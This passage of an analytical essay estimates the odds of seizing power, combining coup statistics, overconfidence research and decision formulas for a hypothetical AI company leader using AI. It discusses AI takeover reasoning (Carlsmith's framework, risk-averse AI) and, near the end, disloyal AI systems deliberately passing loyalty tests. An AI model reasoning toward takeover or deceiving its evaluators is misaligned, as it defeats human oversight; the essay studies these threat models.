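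Sitting leaders can seize power too, by staying past the end of their term or taking powers that belong to others. Zhu counts only those who tried to overstay. In The African Mirror's *What is a self-coup?*, the political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright count illegal moves by elected leaders against targets such as parliaments, courts and election winners. Their 46 cases include South Korea's Yoon Suk Yeol, who declared martial law in December 2024 and had to lift it within hours. They leave out Bolivia's Evo Morales, who got past a term limit in 2017 with the courts' approval.

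Mila Versteeg and her co-authors studied manoeuvres like his in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, which follows 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, according to Democracy Digest's *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*. None ignored the constitution outright, Versteeg told the University of Virginia School of Law, but looked for legal ways around it.

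| Reference class | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coups since 1950 (Powell and Thyne's data) | 491 | 245 | 50% |
| Coups, 1945 to early 2026 (Cline Center) | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| The same, counting conspiracies as failures | 1,161 | 472 | 41% |
| Leaders who tried to overstay, 1945–2024 (Zhu) | 110 | 87 | 79% |
| Self-coups by elected leaders since 1945 (Chin and Wright) | 46 | more than four in five | over 80% |
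| Presidents evading term limits since 2000 (Versteeg and co-authors) | about a third of those whose term ended | two in three | 67% |
| Bids to dominate a continent or the world | no agreed list | disputed | unknown |

The rows for sitting leaders overlap, and their definitions are unsettled. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) complains that researchers disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened.

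Bids for dominance are even harder to count, because the total depends on which cases are included. A list limited to modern Europe could easily contain only failures, such as Napoleon and Hitler, who each conquered much of Europe and lost it within about a decade. A broader list would include the king of Qin, who conquered the rival Chinese states and founded an empire in 221 BC, and Rome, which came to rule the whole Mediterranean coast.

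The 50% success rate for coups is also too high for this estimate, because it counts plotters who held power for only seven days, while a seizure attempt aims at lasting control. Zhu found that leaders who came to power in coups had shorter tenures and a higher risk of removal than those who overstayed. If only a third of successful plotters were still in power five years later, the success rate for five years of control would be about 17%.

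The head of an AI company fits none of these classes well. By Powell and Thyne's definition the plotters must belong to the state, so a company head acting alone would not appear in their data even if he succeeded. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) found that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians only a few. Coups also cluster in certain countries. Zhu counts 23 in Bolivia, 20 in Argentina and 17 in Sudan, together about an eighth of the total. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of Forethought, told Daniel Filan that mature democracies have been fairly robust against military coups but look less robust against power grabs by their own leaders.

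### Why about half of coups succeed

Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that the success rate reveals something about plotters but very little about the governments they attack. Plotters wait, then act as soon as their prospects justify "the risk of hanging". Suppose they break even at a 50% chance of success, and their chance rises slowly from 20% as the government loses supporters. They act when it reaches 50%, so half of such plots succeed, however strong the government was when the plotting began.

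This would explain why the success rate has barely changed while the number of attempts has fallen sharply. If governments become harder to overthrow, fewer plots reach even odds, but those that do still succeed half the time. Capozza adds that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often, which would be strange if firepower decided the outcome but makes sense if weaker plotters wait until their chances are better. Zhu also thinks plotters choose their moments carefully, because attempts occurred in only about 4% of the years in which countries could have had one, and about half of them succeeded.

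If Capozza is right, we cannot tell from the success rate alone whether plotters are overconfident. The table gives three groups of plotters, each of which succeeds half the time and acts when its own estimate of success reaches its break-even probability.

| Plotters' error | Break-even probability | Their estimate when they act | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimate by 15 points | 35% | 35% | 50% |
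| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Overestimate by 15 points | 65% | 65% | 50% |

If we knew that plotters needed a 65% chance to break even, we could conclude that they overestimate their odds. That would require knowing the values in the break-even formula. The penalty for failure is the easiest to find out, since it is often prison, exile or death. What plotters could expect if they did nothing varies widely. Zhu gives the example of Idi Amin, who overthrew Uganda's president in 1971 while the president was trying to remove him from his military command. An officer in that position has little to lose and might reasonably act on a 20% chance, while a general with a secure career might need 80%. Nobody knows how many plotters resembled Amin.

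Capozza's account works best if the odds improve gradually. If a crisis lifts a plot's chance of success from 30% to 80% overnight, plotters who needed only a 50% chance will act at 80%, and the success rate will be higher than their break-even probability. Something similar may explain why sitting leaders succeed so often. Many already command the army and have allies in the courts, so their chances may be well above what they need. They may also demand better odds because they have more to lose, but Zhu thinks failed attempts to overstay are punished less severely than failed coups, which would lower the odds they need. Even so, Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in power for more than a year after a failed self-coup, until his term ended.

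A leader would also be wrong to use the 50% figure as his own chance of success. It is the success rate of people who judged the moment right and acted, and it leaves out everyone who considered a coup and decided against it. The Cline Center's 281 conspiracies cover only a small part of that group, but counting them as failures lowers the rate from 54% to 41%.

### How people near power judge uncertainty

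Since we cannot tell from coups whether plotters overestimate their chances, the next best evidence comes from people who work near power and have stated probabilities that researchers could check. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, collected 63,130 such judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials studying at four military colleges. The participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and in most classes more than 90% of students took part. Each person estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

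When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman scored each judgment by squaring its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better. A 90% chance scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. The statements they rated as likelier were true more often, so they did know something, but their excessive certainty hurt their scores more than their knowledge helped.

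Most of this error is overprecision, and it ran in both directions. Statements that the officials gave a 10% chance of being true were true 32% of the time, so officials tended to underestimate the chances of things they thought very unlikely. Taken alone, this error would not lead someone who starts out doubtful to overrate an attempt.

Friedman's second finding is closer to overestimation. For 280 questions, he gave half the participants one version and the other half its opposite. For example, some judged the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across all the questions they added up to 110%. The officials tended to believe whatever the question proposed. A planner with the same habit might put the chance of success at 55%, and would also put the chance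 of failure at 55% if asked about that instead. The effect is modest, but it favours the outcome the planner has in mind, which is usually success.

Friedman stresses that people put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. Earlier studies of professional intelligence work have given mixed results. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit and found that the analysts were too cautious. Friedman replies that leaders often act on intuition anyway. He cites senior members of George W. Bush's administration, who made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq. The officials surveyed also had no stake in the answers, whereas a leader judging his own plan would badly want one answer to be right.

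In 2006, Dominic Johnson and colleagues asked 200 volunteers to play the leader of a fictional country in a computer war game, according to a New Scientist report reposted by Daily Kos. Players who started wars had ranked themselves 60th out of 200 on average, while those who avoided war had ranked themselves 75th. Those who ranked themselves highest tended to do worst.

The experiment links overconfidence to attacking and to losing, which is close to the worry about a leader who seizes power. But the researchers did not control how confident anyone was, so an aggressive temperament could have produced both the high self-rankings and the wars. Overconfidence also did not lead everyone to fight. The ranks of 200 players must average just over 100, so the peaceful players overrated themselves too, by about 25 places on average, compared with about 40 for the others.

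Johnson has also found conditions in which overconfidence is an advantage. In *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011), simulated states fought one another, and the overconfident ones came to dominate those that judged their chances accurately or too cautiously. Like Johnson and Fowler's model, the simulation adds up results over many fights, so it isn't evidence that any single war is a good idea.

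### What eight failures would tell a leader

Attempts to take over a continent or the world are closest in scale to the worldwide takeover that Forethought fears, but there have been few of them. Suppose a historian lists eight and judges that all failed. Dividing successes by attempts gives a 0% chance of success, which is a poor estimate because it implies that a ninth attempt could not succeed.

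The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

With no successes in eight trials, the rule gives 1/10, or 10%. It follows from a starting assumption, or prior, that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Other starting assumptions are equally defensible. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. It amounts to adding half a success and half a failure, which makes the estimate 0.5/9, or 5.6%. Someone who thinks ordinary coups are relevant might start with their 50% success rate and give it the weight of, say, ten cases, which means adding five successes and five failures.

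| Starting assumption | No cases yet | None in 8 | One in 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Coups at 50%, worth ten cases | 50% | 28% | 32% |

All three begin at 50%, but after the same eight failures the highest estimate is five times the lowest. Adding the Qin conquest, a disputed case, to the list nearly doubles Laplace's figure and almost triples Jeffreys's (last column).

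If the true success rate were 50%, only one in 256 lists of eight bids would contain nothing but failures, so the historian could fairly conclude that such bids do not have even odds. Lower rates are much harder to tell apart. Eight straight failures would occur 17% of the time if the true rate were 20%, 43% if it were 10%, and 85% if it were 2%.

These calculations also treat the eight bids as repeated trials with the same odds, like tosses of one coin. But Napoleon's odds differed from Hitler's, and neither man's are much help in estimating the odds for someone with advanced AI. The formula gives a precise number whether or not the cases are relevant.

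### Does the old record still apply?

The strongest argument that past seizures of power can't supply the odds is Forethought's point that AI could replace the people whose refusal has stopped earlier plotters. According to Chin and Wright, most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites desert the leader. All 190 members of parliament present voted to end South Korean President Yoon's martial law, including 18 from his own party. Davidson told Filan about a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

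If AI made human supporters unnecessary, the most common cause of failure in past attempts would disappear, and past success rates would underestimate a leader's chances. Leaders who held power for seven days might also be more likely to keep it, since Forethought thinks that new rulers could go on to replace even their closest allies with AI. Until such AI works inside governments and armies, a leader would need human supporters much as earlier plotters did.

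Critics can reply that a new route to power brings new ways to fail, none of which appear in the historical record. One is betrayal by the AI systems, which Forethought accepts could happen. Others would probably appear only during the attempt, as unplanned costs did in the first missile programmes and the most novel chemical plants.

Human supporters also make it harder to act on a bad estimate. People asked to join a plot will share the punishment if it fails, so they have good reason to judge its chances for themselves. Capozza models coups as a problem of coordination among elites, each of whom must decide which side to take. If a leader cannot persuade them, the plan is abandoned before anyone records an attempt. The 50% success rate therefore covers only plots that had already persuaded the people they needed. A leader who could do without supporters would not risk their desertion,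 but he might also go ahead with plans that they would have rejected.

By the Swedish method, an untried seizure of power would be at least as likely to fail as an ordinary coup. Forethought's argument gives reason to doubt this, which would make the argument attractive to a leader who wanted to go ahead.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much depends on the disagreement. Suppose half of coups fail, and four-fifths of those failures happen because people refuse to cooperate. If AI prevented every failure caused by refusal, the success rate would rise from 50% to 90%. Now add a chance that the AI route fails in some way that no earlier plotter faced. If that chance is 10%, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it is 45%, the rate is back to about 50%, and if it is 80%, the rate is 18%. The history of coups doesn't help anyone estimate that chance, so the leader would have to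 rely on his own opinion of his AI systems.

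## When does an inflated estimate change the decision?

An overestimate changes a leader's decision only when his break-even probability lies between his true chance of success and the chance he believes he has. Rearranging the break-even formula shows how much the mistake costs him. If p is the chance of success and p* the break-even probability, an attempt is worth more than not trying by

gain = (S − F) × (p − p*)

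Success is worth more than failure, so the gain is positive when p is above p* and negative when p is below it. The leader makes the same calculation using his own estimate instead of p.

The table works this out for a true chance of 20% and a believed chance of 50%. Success is worth 1 throughout.

| Value of not trying (N) | Value of failure (F) | Break-even probability | True gain from trying | Apparent gain | Choice with true odds | Choice with inflated odds |
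|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1% | 0.19 | 0.49 | attempt | attempt |
| 0.35 | 0 | 35% | −0.15 | 0.15 | refrain | attempt |
| 0.9 | 0 | 90% | −0.70 | −0.40 | refrain | refrain |
| 0.35 | −1 | 67.5% | −0.95 | −0.35 | refrain | refrain |
| 0.01 | −1 | 50.5% | −0.61 | −0.01 | refrain | refrain |

At N = 0.01, the leader has almost nothing to lose and would try even with accurate odds. At N = 0.9, he has so much to lose that he would not try even with a 50% chance of success. Of these three values, overestimating his odds changes his decision only at N = 0.35, where it makes an expected loss of 0.15 look like a gain of 0.15.

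In the last two rows, failure is worse than losing everything. If 0 stands for the loss of his money, position and influence, −1 might mean that he also dies, or that his family and allies suffer. With this penalty, even the leader who has almost nothing to lose narrowly decides against an attempt. But the penalty deters a leader less the more confident he is of success. Lowering F from 0 to −1 reduces the value of an attempt by 0.8 for someone who knows he has an 80% chance of failing, by 0.5 for someone who thinks the chance is 50%, and by only 0.05 for someone who is 95% sure of success.

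Small errors rarely change the decision, and the leader loses little when they do. Suppose that 100 leaders each have a true 20% chance of success, and that their break-even probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If they all overestimate their chances by 30 points, 30 of them wrongly go ahead, with an average expected loss of 0.15. If they overestimate by 10 points, 10 wrongly go ahead, with an average expected loss of 0.05. The smaller error reduces the leaders' total expected loss to a ninth, but the number of mistaken attempts only to a third. Everyone else cares about the number of attempts, so the public has more reason than the leaders to want moderate errors corrected.

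An underestimate has the opposite effect. A leader who has a 50% chance of success but believes it is 20% would give up an attempt that was worth making by his own values. Other people would presumably welcome his giving up.

### What the break-even point depends on

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists five factors that decide whether trying to take over the world is rational. Carlsmith, a philosopher, has AI systems in mind as the ones making the choice, but his factors translate easily into the formula. Satisfaction with the best peaceful alternative is N, and ambition, or how much the AI values having taken over, is S. Aversion to a failed takeover determines F, and the AI's own estimate of its chances takes the place of p. The remaining factor is inhibition, meaning how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do in order to succeed. If I is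 the size of that dislike, it comes off the value of success:

p* = (N − F) / (S − I − F)

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith describes an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it, but who would have to lie, steal and then live abroad under a false identity. He assigns no values to the outcomes, but suppose that keeping her job is worth 0.6, life on the run with the money is worth 1, and getting caught is worth 0. Without scruples, she needs a 60% chance of success to try. If her scruples about lying and stealing reduce the value of success by 0.2, she needs 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. At 50%, she stays honest either way. If she overestimated her chance at 70%, only her scruples would keep her from trying.

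Carlsmith assumes that the AI's estimate of its chances is at least decently calibrated, though he notes that one could drop this assumption. The assumption fits his argument that many accounts of AI takeover depend on takeover being very easy and possible in many different ways. An AI in that position can ignore the consequences of failure, because it will almost certainly succeed. It can also look for a route that its inhibitions allow. Then even a slight preference for having taken over is enough for it to try.

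His example is an AI that must make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so it can keep checking that it has. The plan loses its appeal if the attempt has even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed.

An overconfident leader can reach the same position by mistake. If he is 95% sure of success, he hardly thinks about failure, and he may believe he can win without doing anything he would be ashamed of. With S = 1 and F = −1, an attempt then looks worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so he goes ahead unless his present life is worth more than that. If his true chance is 20%, the attempt is actually worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.60. Besides raising p, overestimation on this scale would weaken the two motives, fear and conscience, that restrain people with ordinary odds.

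Carlsmith also warns against judging ambition by the idea of takeover in general. Someone might like to be given a peaceful, prosperous kingdom, but if he could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, he would rule a wasteland. A leader overstates S if he imagines ruling a grateful country when he would rule a frightened and damaged one. This lowers his break-even probability, so a smaller overestimate of his chances is enough to make him try.

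### A prize as large as the long-term future

Forethought warns that new rulers might hold power indefinitely, which could make S much larger. If someone valued power in proportion to its extent and duration, his present life would be worth very little to him compared with controlling the world for thousands of years. If N were one millionth of S and F were 0, the break-even probability would be one in a million. He would then try with any realistic chance of success, so an inflated estimate would make no difference. Correcting his forecast would not remove the danger, because it would come from his values.

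Forethought makes a similar calculation about AI systems in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity, and that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, will cooperate only in return for more than half the universe. An AI for which extra resources matter less and less would accept far less. The paper suggests training AI systems towards a preference of this second kind, with the utility function

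u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is wealth and α measures how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. If α is 0.01 for each dollar, $394 already gives about 98% of the most utility that any amount of money could give. A 51% chance of $394 is therefore worth 0.51 × 0.98, or 0.50, as much as a 50% chance of unlimited wealth.

The paper suggests that risk aversion of this general kind is plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. This fits the sceptic's view that a rich and influential executive has little motive to try. If he already has nearly everything he would enjoy, winning adds almost nothing. His decision then depends on how the chance that an attempt succeeds compares with the chance that he keeps what he has without one. When he is sure of keeping it, N is close to 1. If he thinks he has only a 35% chance of keeping it, and expects ruin otherwise, N is 0.35, which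 is the one row of the table where the error changes the decision.

That leader has to estimate both his chance of success and his chance of keeping his position if he makes no attempt. Underestimating the second does the same damage as overestimating the first. Suppose he correctly gives an attempt a 20% chance, but fear of a rival leads him to put his chance of keeping his position at 15% when it is really 35%. He goes ahead, at an expected loss of 0.15, even though he hasn't overestimated his chance of success.

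Some leaders may care about the future itself more than about their own share of it. For them, a large prize does not necessarily push the break-even probability towards zero, because the future will also happen if they do nothing. Suppose a leader thinks the long-term future would be worth 1 under his rule, 0.7 without it (N), and 0.5 after a failed attempt that damaged his country's institutions (F). His break-even probability is 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%. If he thinks failure would ruin him but barely affect the future, with F at 0.69, it drops to 0.01 / 0.31, or about 3%. In that case, he is more dangerous because he is indifferent to his own fate. He is also more dangerous if he thinks everyone else would manage badly. If he thought the world would do nearly as well without him, with N at 0.9 and F at 0.5, he would need an 80% chance of success.

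### When a deal beats a fight

In a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Matthew Barnett, who worries less about AI takeover than most of his intended readers, argued that an AI might do better without seizing power. Like Carlsmith, he was writing about AI systems. An AI that wanted paperclips, he wrote, could sell its work and lawfully buy a vast number of them. Taking over the world would mean fighting a war, which wastes resources, and many others would resist, including AI systems with goals of their own. The attempt could also fail and leave the AI shut down. An AI that was at all averse to risk would usually do better through compromise and trade.

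Barnett stresses that this does not depend on takeover being hard. As takeover gets easier, its advantage over compromise may shrink, perhaps because an actor strong enough to win easily can also get good terms in a bargain. In the formula, N would rise along with p. He adds that if powerful agents always had reason to overthrow people who did not share their values, history would contain many more attempts.

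One reader replied that the peaceful alternative would be worth close to nothing to a powerful AI, because the AI's values would barely overlap with ours and people could not credibly promise it a share of the future. This objection is weaker for a human leader, who already owns property that courts protect and shares many of his neighbours' interests. Barnett's argument is therefore more persuasive about an AI company's chief executive than about an AI, unless the executive wants to rule, because no lawful bargain gives one person lasting control over everyone else.

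Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are less hopeful about compromise between people and human-level AI systems with conflicting goals. They argue that the default is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Suppose that peace is worth 0.6 to each side, a war that both sides start is worth 0.3, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 0.8, and being the one attacked is worth 0.1. Each side then does better by attacking, both when the other is peaceful (0.8 rather than 0.6) and when the other attacks (0.3 rather than 0.1). Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems certain legal rights could change these incentives.

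Two rival company leaders could fall into a similar trap if each believed the other was about to seize power. This could happen even to leaders with accurate estimates, because waiting to become the victim is worth so little to them. But human rivals already live under laws and can make contracts that courts enforce, and Salib and Goldstein want to extend this kind of arrangement to AI.

Overconfidence can also prevent a compromise that would otherwise suit both sides. Suppose a leader and a government are in dispute over something worth 1, and a fight would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The leader's true chance of winning is 20%, so fighting is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to him and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the government. Any settlement that gives him between 0.1 and 0.3 leaves both sides better off than a fight. But if he thinks his chance is 50%, he values fighting at 0.4 and will accept nothing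 less, while the government will give no more than 0.3. The leader's overestimate alone has ruled out the deal that Barnett expects rational parties to reach.

### When several things must all go right

Much smaller errors can produce an error of 30 percentage points in the estimated chance of success if success depends on several things going right. Suppose five things must go right, each with a 70% chance once the earlier ones have. The chance that all five go right is 0.7⁵, or 17%. A leader who gives each a 90% chance would estimate 0.9⁵, or 59%.

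| Things that must go right | Overall chance at 90% each | Overall chance at 70% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |

The same 20-point error on each condition multiplies the overall estimate by 1.3 with one condition, 3.5 with five and 12 with ten. A 15-point error on each of five conditions is enough to produce the example at the start of this section, since 0.72⁵ is about 20% and 0.87⁵ is about 50%.

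Plans with more conditions also look less likely to work, even to an optimist. If the break-even probability is 35%, a leader who gives each condition a 90% chance goes ahead when there are five conditions, because he puts the plan's overall chance at 59%. He doesn't go ahead when there are ten, because his estimate falls just below 35%. This assumes that he multiplies the probabilities. Planners who dismiss each threat because it is individually unlikely, as Kahneman and Tversky described, may feel about 90% sure of the whole plan when each of its ten parts has a 90% chance.

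Multiplying can also produce an estimate that is too low, and a critic can make almost any project look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps and ignoring alternative ways to complete them. The conditions may share a cause, for example if all of them depend on whether the leader's AI is as capable as he thinks. If five conditions at 70% succeed or fail together, the chance of meeting all five is 70%, not 17%. The 17% is right only if 70% is the chance of each condition given that the earlier ones were met. There may also be more than one way to meet a condition. With two independent ways, each with a 70% chance, the chance of meeting the condition is 1 − 0.3² = 91%, and the chance of meeting all five rises to 62%.

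The AI systems must be loyal to the leader, and this condition has no obvious substitute. The AI Futures Project points out a tension in its own scenario, which assumes both that developers succeed in giving AI systems the goals they intend and that nobody can confidently tell what goals the systems have. It asks how anyone could make sure the goals are the intended ones if nobody can tell what they are. Safety researchers at the leading companies tend to be more pessimistic than their colleagues about giving AI systems the right goals, and the team thinks the first assumption might well be false.

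The opening section treated disloyal systems as one more way to fail, and the leader exactly broke even with a 70% chance that the systems were loyal and a 50% chance of success if they were. But disloyal systems might be worse for him than an ordinary failure, since he could lose control of the future along with everyone else. Suppose betrayal is worth −1, ordinary failure 0, success 1 and not trying 0.35. With a 70% chance of loyalty, the attempt is worth 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.05, far less than not trying. He would need to be 90% sure the systems were loyal to break even. If loyal systems made success certain, he would still need to be 67.5% sure.

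He cannot easily reach that level of confidence by testing the systems, because a capable disloyal system would try to pass the tests. Suppose that a loyal system passes a test 99% of the time and a disloyal one 90% of the time. A leader who began at 70% should be only 72% sure after a pass:

(0.7 × 0.99) / (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90) = 0.72

A leader who treats the pass as near-proof of loyalty makes a large error about the condition everything else depends on. If loyal and disloyal systems looked exactly alike from the outside, as the AI Futures Project suggests they nearly would, no amount of observation would give him a reason to change his 70% estimate.

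### Too certain to wait

So far the leader has chosen between trying and never trying, but he might also wait. Overprecision doesn't change the expected value of a single gamble, but it affects the value of learning more before he decides, because that value depends on how uncertain he thinks he is.

Suppose two leaders both put their average chance at 50%, with N at 0.35 and F at 0, and that waiting would reveal the true chance. The uncertain leader thinks the true chance is either 20% or 80%, equally likely. The overprecise leader thinks it is either 45% or 55%. If they act now, both expect 0.5.

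The uncertain leader would go ahead if the chance of success turned out to be 80% and refrain if it were 20%. His expected payoff from learning which is true is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.575, which is 0.075 more than he expects without learning it. The overprecise leader would go ahead whichever figure he learned, so he gains nothing from learning it. If waiting lowers each leader's expected payoff by 0.05, the uncertain leader waits and the overprecise one acts.

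If the true chance is 20%, the leader who waits finds this out and refrains, which saves him an expected loss of 0.15. The overprecise leader has the same average estimate and the same values, but he never learns that he was wrong. Overprecision does not inflate his estimate, but it keeps him from correcting an inflated one. Finance chiefs stayed overprecise even though they got far more feedback than he would.

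Being too sure of an estimate can also stop a leader from acting. If he needs a 35% chance to break even and is sure that his chance is 30%, he will refrain, and he will not look for evidence that it might really be 60%. Overprecision preserves whichever decision he starts with, which is particularly dangerous if he is already too optimistic.

A leader who fears a rival will expect to lose a lot by waiting. If he thinks a delay would lower his expected value by 0.1, even the uncertain leader acts at once, because learning would raise it by only 0.075. Waiting also helps only if it brings relevant evidence. A leader might learn more about his AI systems in a year, but he could learn little about how people would respond to an attempt that nobody knew he was considering.

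### Correcting an estimate without a precedent

A leader who suspected himself of overconfidence could try to correct his estimate by combining it with an outside one. Kahneman and Tversky's correction for planners was a weighted average of the two, but this works badly when the outside estimate is very low. Suppose the outside estimate is one in a thousand, the leader's own is 60%, and his own deserves a weight of 0.3. The weighted average is about 18%, and it could not fall below 18% even if the outside estimate were zero.

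Forecasters often average log-odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 60% chance has odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 for an even chance, positive above it and negative below it, and they have no upper or lower limit, so a very small probability can outweigh a moderate one in the average. With the one-in-a-thousand outside estimate and the same weight of 0.3 on the 60% estimate, this method gives a probability of 0.9%.

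Suppose now that the outside estimate, or prior, is 10%, which is what Laplace's rule gave after eight failures in a row. The log-odds are −2.20 for 10% and 0.41 for the leader's 60%. The combined figure is

0.7 × (−2.20) + 0.3 × 0.41 = −1.42

which converts back to a probability of about 20%. At a break-even probability of 35%, the correction changes the leader's decision from trying to refraining.

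The answer depends heavily on the weight and the prior, both of which people can dispute. The table gives the corrected estimate for a leader whose own figure is 60%.

| Weight on the leader's own estimate | Prior of 2% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 13% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 20% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 41% | 50% |

With a prior of 10%, the corrected estimate exceeds 35% if the weight is above about 0.61. With a prior of 28%, a weight of 0.25 is enough. Neither weight is absurd, so the leader could keep his original decision by choosing a weight that nobody can show to be wrong.

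Researchers could measure the weight to give founders' forecasts by collecting thousands of them, recording which firms survived, and finding the weight that best predicted the results. Since the forecasts that Hyytinen and colleagues studied barely distinguished the survivors from the rest, that weight would presumably be close to zero. Students' predictions about their theses were more informative, so they would get a higher weight.

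No such calculation is possible for a seizure attempt, because none are on record and it would take many to measure the weight a leader's own estimate deserves. Suppose the prior is 10% and leaders who make an attempt believe they have a 60% chance. A weight of 0.3 implies that about 20% of them succeed, and a weight of 0.7 implies 41%. Distinguishing between these rates by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) would take about 25 attempts. The attempts would have to be made under similar conditions by leaders who had honestly recorded their estimates beforehand, and the first success might prevent any others.

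A leader who borrows a weight from another field must still decide whether his judgment is more like a founder's or a student's. The research on novelty suggests a lower weight than for familiar ventures, but not how much lower. A leader who trusts his own judgment will tend to choose a high weight for the same reason that his estimate is high. If several leaders face the choice, each will choose his own weight.

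## Why might the most optimistic leader be the one who acts?

If several leaders could attempt to seize power, the one who rates his chances highest is the most likely to try. His estimate may be the highest because he overestimates his chances the most. This can happen even if leaders judge the odds correctly on average, so it adds to any general overconfidence.

### Picking what one overrates

Van den Steen (2004) showed in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that rational people who start from different beliefs tend to be too optimistic about the actions they choose. Someone who picks the action he thinks most likely to succeed will more often pick one whose chances he overrates than one whose chances he underrates.

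Suppose three people are each choosing a business to open from the same list, and every business on it has a 40% chance of lasting five years. The table shows each person's estimate of that chance for each business.

| | Café | Bakery | Bicycle shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Ben | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Carla | 40% | 20% | 60% |

Each person's estimates average 40%, so none of the three is an optimist. But Ana opens the café, Ben the bakery and Carla the bicycle shop, and each gives their own business a 60% chance of lasting. Each also thinks the others have chosen badly. Ana, for example, gives Ben's bakery 40% and Carla's shop 20%. The owners in the 1985 survey, who rated their own businesses well above similar ones, could have reached that view in the same way.

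Van den Steen found that such people also credit their successes to their own choices and blame their failures on outside events. The head of a successful AI company who did this would see his past successes as proof of his good judgment.

The second effect comes from errors in analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that much on average.

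The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the decision maker is then more likely to pick the best one. In *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that if each option is worth 1 more than the next, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. Their original paper gave the disappointment as 0.22 because of a simulation error. With gaps of 3, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

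Ana, Ben and Carla would each defend their estimates, because they disagree about the facts. Smith and Winkler's decision maker knows that his estimates contain errors, so he can lower the highest one before relying on it.

A leader who considered several plans would face the same problem. Suppose he has ten, each with a true 20% chance of success, and judges each with an independent random error in log-odds with a standard deviation of 1. The plan he judges best will typically seem to have about a 54% chance, compared with about 37% if he had only three plans. Considering more plans therefore tends to raise his estimate of the best one, even when none is better than the others.

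People do not seem to allow for this. Across four studies in Feiler, Tong and Ivantsova's *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, students and managers behaved as if they were unaware of it and were too optimistic about the options they chose. The theory predicts that people overrate an option before they choose it, whereas Cooper and colleagues suspected that their business owners' optimism came after the choice.

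According to The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017), the paper also says that people are more likely to overestimate the option they choose when they are more uncertain about their options. An unprecedented venture would be especially prone to this error, since there is little to keep estimates close to the truth.

### When one person is enough

The third effect can arise with only one plan, if several people could each carry it out. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England. He reportedly said they "could do little harm". Their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate the curse. When any one member of a group can take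 an action that affects everyone, the action is taken too often, because the person who most overrates it decides for the whole group.

Their model has N people, each of whom wants to act only if the action's true value V is positive. Each estimates V with an independent random error. If V is negative, each person has some probability p of wrongly thinking it positive, and the chance that at least one does so is

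P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With V at −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. With four people, P is already about 50%.

The winner's curse in auctions works in much the same way. The highest bidder has often paid too much. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the other bidders, all of whom thought the item was worth less than the winner paid, may include everyone in the world with an interest in it.

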